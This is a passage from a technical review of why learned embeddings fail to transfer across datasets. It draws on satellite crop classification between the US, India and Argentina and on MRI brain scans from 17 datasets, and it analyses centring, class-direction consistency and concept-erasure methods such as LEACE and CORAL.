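Target labels helped far more than any correction that didn't use them. Goyal and colleagues added 5, 20 or 50 labelled target fields per class to the source data, then trained a second forest on those target fields alone.

| Training data | Embeddings, tested in India | Embeddings, tested in the US | NDVI, tested in India | NDVI, tested in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
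| Source only | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Source and 5 target fields per class | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Source and 50 target fields per class | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 5 target fields per class alone | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 50 target fields per class alone | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

With embeddings, a classifier trained on only five Indian fields per class did as well as one trained on fifty per class plus the American data. Across five feature sets, both transfer directions and three amounts of labelling, training on the target data alone was at least as good as adding the source data in 27 of 30 comparisons. In the other three, adding the source data raised the score by at most 0.03. Without the comparison in the last two rows, the rise from 0.10 to 0.50 would have looked like a successful transfer.

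The small share of Indian fields probably explains part of the harm. Fifty fields per class make up about 7% of the pooled training set, and five per class make up under 1%. The forest weighted the classes equally, but not the two countries. Giving the Indian fields more weight might have worked better. Still, in the earlier calculation for two sources separated by a common offset, a 10% share recovered much of the loss, which is another hint that the difference here is not a common offset.

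The American score of 0.96 from five fields per class looks too high, probably because crop and county are linked. Nearly all the rice is in the Mississippi county, so a classifier could identify rice by recognising that county's landscape, which takes only a few examples. The Indian scores are a safer guide to how well a classifier can do with fifty labels per class. There, the spectral bands, trained on Indian fields alone, beat the embeddings at every amount of labelling, scoring 0.72 against 0.64 at fifty per class. Combining all the features gave 0.83.

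### More counties helped within the United States

Data from elsewhere can still be useful. In the test on left-out American counties, the embeddings' score rose steadily with the number of counties in the training set.

| Training counties | Embeddings | Harmonic | NDVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

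As with the pooled years in Laos, the larger sets contained both more fields and more variety, so the table does not show how much each contributed. But a forest trained on a single county scored only 0.49 in another, and no transfer to India used more than one source country. Training data from Pakistan or Bangladesh might help in India in a way that data from a fifth American county would not.

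Similar climate and soil may help make a source useful. Embeddings did worst in the two left-out counties whose climate and soil differed most from those of the training counties, although five counties are too few to establish a trend. The pattern did not hold between continents. The forest trained on American data scored 0.03 on the third of Indian fields with conditions closest to those in its training data and 0.21 on the third with conditions furthest from them.

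### What else changed with the continent

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the embeddings encode the local landscape, which differs between the two regions. They also list several other things that changed, so the transfer from the United States to India does not test the effect of distance alone.

The most obvious difference is field size. For each American field, the researchers averaged the embeddings over a window of 320 by 320 metres, or about 10 hectares, and the median field covered 36 hectares. For India they used 160 by 160 metres, or 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the median field of 0.15 hectares. An American vector is therefore an average over mostly one crop, while an Indian vector is an average over many neighbouring fields. If those fields were a random mix of the local crops, the distance between class centroids would shrink to about a seventeenth. The score of 0.83 within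 India rules out that much shrinkage, but some mixing is hard to avoid. The other feature sets used averages over the field itself, so this difference affected only the embeddings.

There is some evidence of the same problem from Senegal, where over 90% of the labelled fields are smaller than 2 hectares. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal*, Lisaius, Keshav and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data from 2018 or 2019 and tested them on the other year in the same area. Classifiers using AlphaEarth embeddings scored a macro-F1 of 0.18 in one direction and 0.24 in the other, compared with 0.33 in both for TESSERA, another set of embeddings. Lisaius and colleagues suspect that AlphaEarth blurs small fields because it uses spatial context. However, ordinary satellite features scored even lower, at 0.15 to 0.18, and the surveyors seem to have changed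 how they recorded crops between the two years.

The sampling unit also changed. The Indian units are fields that surveyors outlined, while the American units are patches of a single crop on the Cropland Data Layer, where one patch can span several farms.

The timing of the growing seasons also differs. Each AlphaEarth vector summarises a calendar year, which contains the whole season of an American maize field. Farmers sowed the Indian crop in late 2020 and harvested it by April 2021, so the 2021 vector covers only the second half of that crop's life, followed by months in which the field was bare or grew something else.

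Using images from the wrong season can greatly reduce accuracy by itself. Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a NASA and IBM network trained on American fields to label crops from three images taken over a season. Average accuracy was 65% at new American sites and 40% in Europe. At eight sites, they kept the place, year and reference map the same but replaced the three images with ones from outside the growing season. At Urbana in Illinois, accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, while the network's average confidence fell only from 0.78 to 0.57. Across the eight sites, F1 for crops fell to 12–19% of its in-season value, while F1 for water, towns and natural vegetation kept at least 66% of its value. This is a different network with a different kind of input, and an annual summary cannot miss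 a season as completely as three badly timed images can. But part of the loss between the United States and India could come from differences in the crop calendar.

### From the United States to Argentina

*Harvesting AlphaEarth* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these complications by predicting average crop yields for whole counties, which made small fields and window sizes matter less. It measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average yield, and negative for anything worse. Within the United States, a random forest trained on AlphaEarth embeddings predicted soybean yields with an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for one trained on ordinary satellite and weather features. When models trained in the United States were applied to Argentina, R² was 0.27 with the ordinary features and −2.13 with the embeddings.

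The embeddings also transferred poorly within the American Corn Belt, where the source of the yield figures and the method of computing the features stayed the same. Models of maize yield trained in the eastern states and tested in the western ones had an R² of 0.02 with embeddings and 0.66 with ordinary features. The gap was much smaller in the other direction, with an R² of 0.51 for embeddings and 0.60 for ordinary features. The mismatches in Goyal and colleagues' data are therefore unlikely to be the only reason these embeddings transfer poorly.

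When Ma and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, the eastern and western counties formed separate groups that overlapped mainly along the border. They suggest that AlphaEarth's training may be the cause, because the network had to reproduce elevation and gravity as well as satellite images and also learned from Wikipedia articles about particular places, all of which could make its vectors specific to a region. The two groups could still differ by a common offset, though, and predictions that are all too high or too low by the same amount can produce a strongly negative R². Unlike the Indian experiment, this one gives no evidence against a common offset.

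Two classification tasks in the same study went better. One was recognising fields with cover crops, which farmers grow between harvests to protect the soil. Embeddings were 88% accurate when the classifier was trained in the east and tested in the west, and 48% accurate in the other direction, compared with 84% and 52% for ordinary features. The embeddings were 3 to 6 percentage points behind ordinary features at telling heavily ploughed fields from lightly ploughed ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that cover cropping and ploughing depend less on the region than yields do.

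## Brain scans from 17 datasets: displaced centroids or different class directions

Standardising each country's embeddings did not fix the crop classifiers, but the two countries differed in too many ways to tell why. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested the cause more directly, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. They subtracted each dataset's displacement, accounting for class mix, then checked whether a classifier worked on datasets it was not trained on.

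The classifier had to recognise a scan's sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. The fluid around the brain is dark in a T1 image and bright in a T2 image. FLAIR resembles T2 with the fluid darkened, and T1c is a T1 image taken after a contrast agent is injected. Luu and Tuchinov chose sequence as the label because every scan has one, whereas disease labels barely overlap between datasets.

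The 17 public datasets cover brain tumours, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy adults. Luu and Tuchinov took at most about 300 scans from each, for a total of 4,167. Ten datasets contain several sequences, and the other seven contain one.

They turned each scan into a feature vector in eight ways, without retraining any network. The simplest used 26 image statistics, such as intensity percentiles, and another used a convolutional network with random weights. The other six used pretrained networks. MedicalNet was trained on MRI and computed tomography (CT) scans, and SwinUNETR on CT alone. BrainIAC and BrainFM are foundation models for brain MRI. 3DINO was trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, and SAM-Med3D on about 22,000.

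Luu and Tuchinov held out each dataset in turn, trained a linear probe on the other 16, and tested it on the one held out. For comparison, they trained probes on some patients in each dataset and tested them on other patients in the same dataset. The scores are balanced accuracy, which is the share of scans labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes.

| Features | Sequence, within one dataset | Sequence, on a dataset left out | Source dataset identified |
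|---|---|---|---|
| 26 image statistics | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Untrained network | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| MedicalNet | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| BrainIAC | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| BrainFM | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 3DINO | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The sequence scores are averages over the ten datasets with several sequences, where always answering "T1" would score 0.30. The comparison slightly exaggerates the loss from transfer, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset chooses only among that dataset's sequences, while a transferred probe always chooses among four. But probes trained on all the datasets together also chose among four and scored 0.72 to 0.95 on new patients.

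On the seven single-sequence datasets, accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.97. Six of these datasets contain only T1 scans, so always answering "T1" would score 0.86, and only 3DINO did better.

The last column gives the accuracy of a probe that identifies which of the 17 datasets a scan came from. Chance is 0.06, so all eight sets of features reveal the source. This does not explain the failures, because 3DINO's features identify the dataset best and also transfer best. Much of the information about the source is in the scans before any network processes them. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank brain scans to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels and trained a linear classifier to identify which of six sites each scan came from. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

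### Two ways of centring a dataset

Luu and Tuchinov tested for a displacement with two kinds of centring. Label-free centring is ordinary recentring, which can go wrong when the class mix differs. Class-balanced centring averages the scans of each sequence separately, then subtracts the mean of those averages. This mean is the dataset's centre, c, and it counts each sequence equally however many scans it has. Computing c for the target requires the target's labels, so class-balanced centring is useful only as a test.

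If a common offset were the cause, class-balanced centring would have to restore the lost accuracy. Suppose the target differs from the training datasets only by an offset δ. The centroid of each sequence m moves from μₘ to μₘ + δ, and the centre moves from c to c + δ. After centring, the centroid is at

(μₘ + δ) − (c + δ) = μₘ − c,

which is where it lies in the training data. The spread around it has not changed either, so the probe should do about as well as it does within a single dataset.

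Neither kind of centring changed accuracy significantly for any set of features (p ≥ 0.16), and most scores fell slightly. 3DINO gained 0.06, about a quarter of what it had lost between datasets. The two kinds of centring agreed to within 0.01, so differences in class mix do not explain why label-free centring brought no significant benefit. Ten held-out datasets are too few to detect a small gain reliably, but full recovery would have required gains of 0.24 to 0.45.

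This argument, however, holds only if all the datasets contain the same sequences. If a dataset contains only T1 scans, its centre is its T1 centroid, so centring moves those scans to the origin, whereas in a centred dataset with all four sequences the origin is the middle of the classes. The six T1-only datasets supply 1,349 scans, about a third of the total, and Luu and Tuchinov do not say whether they treated them differently. If they did not, centring may have blurred the T1 class in the training data and cancelled part of the gain. The case against a common offset therefore also depends on their second measurement, which excludes the single-sequence datasets.

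### Do the class directions agree?

That measurement is direction consistency. For each sequence in a dataset, Luu and Tuchinov computed the vector from the dataset's centre to the sequence's centroid,

oₘ = μₘ − c.

For each sequence, they took the cosine between this vector in the held-out dataset and the mean of the same vectors in the training datasets, then averaged the cosines over the sequences. The score is 1 if every sequence differs from the centre in the same direction as in training, and 0 if the directions are at right angles on average. A common offset does not affect the score, because δ cancels as before.

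In one example, two uncorrelated features each have a standard deviation of 1. In every training dataset, T1 is centred at (0, 0) and T2 at (4, 0). The probe uses only the first feature, with its boundary at 2, and is 97.7% accurate. Three possible targets are all centred at (5, 5), and in each the T1 and T2 centroids are still 4 apart.

| T1 and T2 centroids in the target | Direction consistency | Accuracy before centring | Accuracy after centring |
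|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) and (7, 5) | 1 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
| (4, 3.3) and (6, 6.7) | 0.5 | 51.1% | 84.1% |
| (5, 3) and (5, 7) | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Centring removes the displacement in each case, but it restores accuracy only where the class directions agree. A probe trained on any of these targets would be 97.7% accurate on that target, so the information needed to separate the classes is still present. The target in the middle row is both displaced and rotated, so centring still helps a lot. Centring did not improve accuracy for most of the brain features, which suggests that displacement caused few of their errors.

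The earlier formula for a class direction turned by an angle θ, Φ(−(Δ/2) cos θ), gives the middle row's error of 15.9% after centring. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows that the formula holds approximately for centred targets in general if Δ is replaced by g, the distance between the target's centroids divided by the standard deviation of the target's scores along the probe. Good transfer therefore needs both well-separated classes and similar class directions.

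This explains why BrainIAC scored only 0.50 on new datasets while 3DINO scored 0.72, even though their consistencies were nearly equal, at 0.46 and 0.45. With two equally spread classes and a cosine of 0.46, a gap of g = 4 gives an accuracy of 97.7% within a dataset and 82.1% after transfer. A gap of 2 gives 84.1% and 67.7%. The measured accuracies within datasets were close to the calculated 97.7% and 84.1%, at 0.97 for 3DINO and 0.84 for BrainIAC. Luu and Tuchinov also conclude that BrainIAC's sequences differ in consistent directions but by too little.

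Among the other features, consistency was 0.11 to 0.21 for the image statistics, the untrained network, MedicalNet and SwinUNETR, 0.30 for BrainFM and 0.48 for SAM-Med3D. Luu and Tuchinov compared consistency with accuracy on each held-out dataset, for the eight sets of features and three controls. The Spearman correlation was 0.60 over all 110 combinations. It averaged 0.57 within a single set of features, so consistency also helps to explain which datasets a given network fails on. Some correlation is inevitable, because consistency is calculated using the target's labels and measures the geometry that a linear probe depends on.

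Two versions that use no target labels are therefore more informative. One measures how well the training datasets agree with each other. Across the 11 sets of features, this agreement had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on new datasets (p = 0.02). The other version groups the unlabelled target scans into clusters and matches them to the sequences by direction, much as the Landsat researchers matched clusters by brightness. Its correlation with accuracy across held-out datasets averaged 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the probe's own confidence. The correlation was much higher for SAM-Med3D (0.92) and 3DINO (0.79), whose sequences form clear clusters.

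Weighting the cosine by the target's covariance, so that directions in which the data hardly vary have little effect, might do better still. Ying and colleagues tested this on the weights of probes trained on 24 text datasets. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance in AUROC on the target in every condition they tested, while the plain cosine explained as little as 6%.

### Four attempts to remove the dataset signal

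Luu and Tuchinov also tried to make the features less specific to their dataset, using four standard methods:

- INLP (iterative nullspace projection), from *Null It Out* (2020), trains a linear classifier to recognise the dataset, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats.
- LEACE, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), makes the smallest change to the features that gives all the training datasets the same mean.
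- CORAL, the covariance alignment already tried on hyperspectral images, here gives each dataset the mean and covariance of the training data.
- Adversarial training passes the features through a small network that learns to make a dataset classifier fail. As *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes, it reverses the sign of that classifier's gradient before the gradient reaches the network.

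Each method had a control that should not help. The control for INLP and LEACE deleted the same number of random directions. The control for CORAL aligned to the wrong dataset, and the one for adversarial training used an untrained network of the same shape. The table gives balanced accuracy for the sequence on held-out datasets.

| Features | Unchanged | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
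| 26 image statistics | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| MedicalNet | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SwinUNETR | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| BrainIAC | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

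None of the 32 combinations improved accuracy significantly, and seven reduced it significantly. For the seven networks, deleting dataset directions with INLP or LEACE was never significantly better than deleting random directions. CORAL beat its control, which was alignment to the wrong dataset, but that control scored only 0.25 to 0.33, about as low as always predicting the same class.

INLP and adversarial training were weak tests of the idea, because a probe could still identify which dataset the networks' features came from with an accuracy of 0.67 to 0.91. LEACE reduced the probe's accuracy to between 0.03 and 0.26, and CORAL reduced it to 0.11 or less, but neither method improved accuracy on new datasets.

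Rahbar found earlier that INLP and ComBat, which adjusts the mean and spread of each site's features, did not significantly improve results on held-out sites. Rahbar attributed this to the features containing little clinical information. That can't be the reason here, since every set of features identifies the sequence well within a dataset.

### Why removal destroys class information

LEACE and centring both make the dataset means equal. Centring subtracts a different vector from each dataset, but LEACE applies the same transformation to every scan, so it can remove an offset only by deleting the offset's whole direction, along with any class information in that direction.

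In the earlier two-feature example, the classes are centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3) in one source, and both are shifted by (4, 0) in the other. Subtracting each source's centre keeps both features and gives 98.3% accuracy on both sources. LEACE leaves only the information in the second feature, which gives 93.3%. A classifier trained on the first source alone scores 62.0% on the second, so erasure can help when both classes shift by the same offset. But if the offset is parallel to the class direction, erasing it also removes the information that separates the classes.

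LEACE deleted information about the sequence in the brain data. Across the seven networks, it lowered accuracy in identifying the sequence within the pooled training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, whereas deleting 15 random directions lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.05. Rahbar saw a more extreme effect when using a network's features to outline brain regions. Deleting the site directions at all five stages of the network reduced Dice, a measure of overlap with the reference outlines, from 0.84 to 0.18, whereas deleting as many random directions left it at 0.83.

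Luu and Tuchinov attribute the loss to the disagreement between class directions. They argue that if the sequences differ in a separate way in each dataset, the directions that distinguish the datasets include those sequence differences. For LEACE, however, class mix is at least as plausible a cause, because LEACE deletes only differences between dataset means. In a dataset with equal numbers of each sequence, the vectors from the centre to the sequence centroids add up to zero, so they don't affect the mean, whichever way they point, but they do affect it when the numbers are unequal. Six of the datasets contain only T1 scans and one contains only FLAIR, so some of the differences between dataset means are largely differences between sequences.

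He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for two classes and two groups. Suppose that after erasure the class centroids a₀ and a₁ are the same in two datasets, and that class 1 makes up a share p of one dataset and q of the other. The dataset means are then

a₀ + p(a₁ − a₀) and a₀ + q(a₁ − a₀).

If p and q differ, these means are equal only if a₀ = a₁, and then centroids can no longer separate the classes. So a method that makes the overall means equal must either remove the difference between the class centroids or leave at least one class with different centroids in the two datasets.

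He and colleagues also developed a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each class instead. They tested it on chest X-rays by trying to erase the signs of chest tubes, which are much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost. Applying it to the brain scans would help show how much of the damage came from unequal class mixes and how much from class directions that differ between datasets.

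Class mix probably harmed CORAL as well. A dataset with only T1 scans has no variance between sequences, so CORAL stretches its T1 scans until they vary as much as the pooled training data. Accuracy in classifying the sequence fell by 0.26 to 0.28 within the training datasets for every network.

### Which networks transferred

3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained network on all ten held-out datasets, by an average of 0.23 and 0.20 (p = 0.002 for each). The two brain-specific models, BrainIAC and BrainFM, did not, and their advantages of 0.01 and 0.06 were not significant.

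Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the difference. BrainIAC and BrainFM were trained on scans with the skull removed, but most of the 17 datasets retain it. On the five multi-sequence datasets without skulls, they scored 0.55 and 0.64, well below SAM-Med3D at 0.75 and 3DINO at 0.81. One of the ten held-out datasets may have been in the training data of the two broader models, but leaving it out did not reduce their advantage. 3DINO's architecture with random weights scored 0.50, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the difference.

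The control with random weights also complicates the explanation based on directions. Directional consistency was already 0.44 before training and only 0.45 after, while accuracy within a dataset rose from 0.86 to 0.97. Training apparently helped 3DINO mostly by moving the sequences further apart relative to their spread, and much less by making their directions more consistent.

Luu and Tuchinov suggest that training on a broad range of scans leads a network to represent contrast the same way across datasets, but they call this a hypothesis because each group has only two models. MedicalNet is a partial counterexample because it was trained on both MRI and CT but scored only 0.44.

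MedicalNet's scores depended heavily on the method used to scale the brightness of its input. The standard method subtracted the mean of the non-zero voxels and divided by their standard deviation. Setting the brightness range from the lowest and highest percentiles instead, as 3DINO does, raised MedicalNet's consistency from 0.21 to 0.37 and its accuracy on new datasets from 0.44 to 0.60 (p = 0.03). Switching 3DINO to the standard method reduced its consistency from 0.45 to 0.34 and its accuracy from 0.72 to 0.62 (p = 0.01).

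This simple change to the input helped MedicalNet more than any of the four removal methods helped any network. It also means that the centring tests cannot rule out a radiometric difference between the scans as the source of class directions that disagree in the features, because a deep network can turn a uniform change in brightness into shifts that differ from image to image.

### Sex as a second label

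The sequence is an unusual label because sequences differ in contrast. Scanner settings also vary between hospitals, so the differences between classes are partly the same kind as the differences between datasets. Luu and Tuchinov therefore repeated the test using the patient's sex as the label, which ten of the datasets record, for 2,186 scans.

Accuracy on held-out datasets was between 0.51 and 0.69, where guessing gives 0.50. Direction consistency again correlated with accuracy, but more weakly (0.42). This time, centring helped with some of the features.

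| Features | Unchanged | Label-free centring | LEACE | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 image statistics | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Untrained network | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| MedicalNet | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| BrainFM | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Only the image statistics showed significant gains, with centring (p = 0.004) and with CORAL (p = 0.002). Part of the failure with these features was evidently a displacement, which CORAL could correct because it includes centring. Some of that displacement may come from differences in MRI sequence. One of the ten datasets contains only FLAIR scans and three contain only T1, so their means would differ even if all the scans came from the same scanner.

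The evidence about class directions is weaker for sex than for the sequence. Luu and Tuchinov give no accuracy for sex within a single dataset, so some of the features may contain little information about sex. Rahbar's probes predicted sex only weakly at every depth of the networks tested, even when the training and test scans came from the same sites.

All these results also come from linear probes on networks with fixed weights. A non-linear classifier could combine several class directions, and retraining the network could align them, as retraining on matched scans may have done for the tissue slides. The public brain datasets contain different patients, so they have no matched scans.

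An experiment with drawings suggests that the problem also occurs outside brain scans. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated scenes with the same layout of people and animals in two drawing styles. They trained linear probes on features from DINOv3, a general image network, to predict where each figure stood, then tested them on the other style after centring each style's features. The correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. With random network weights, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. Adding a constant to every prediction does not change the correlation, so an offset common to all images in a style could not have caused either drop.
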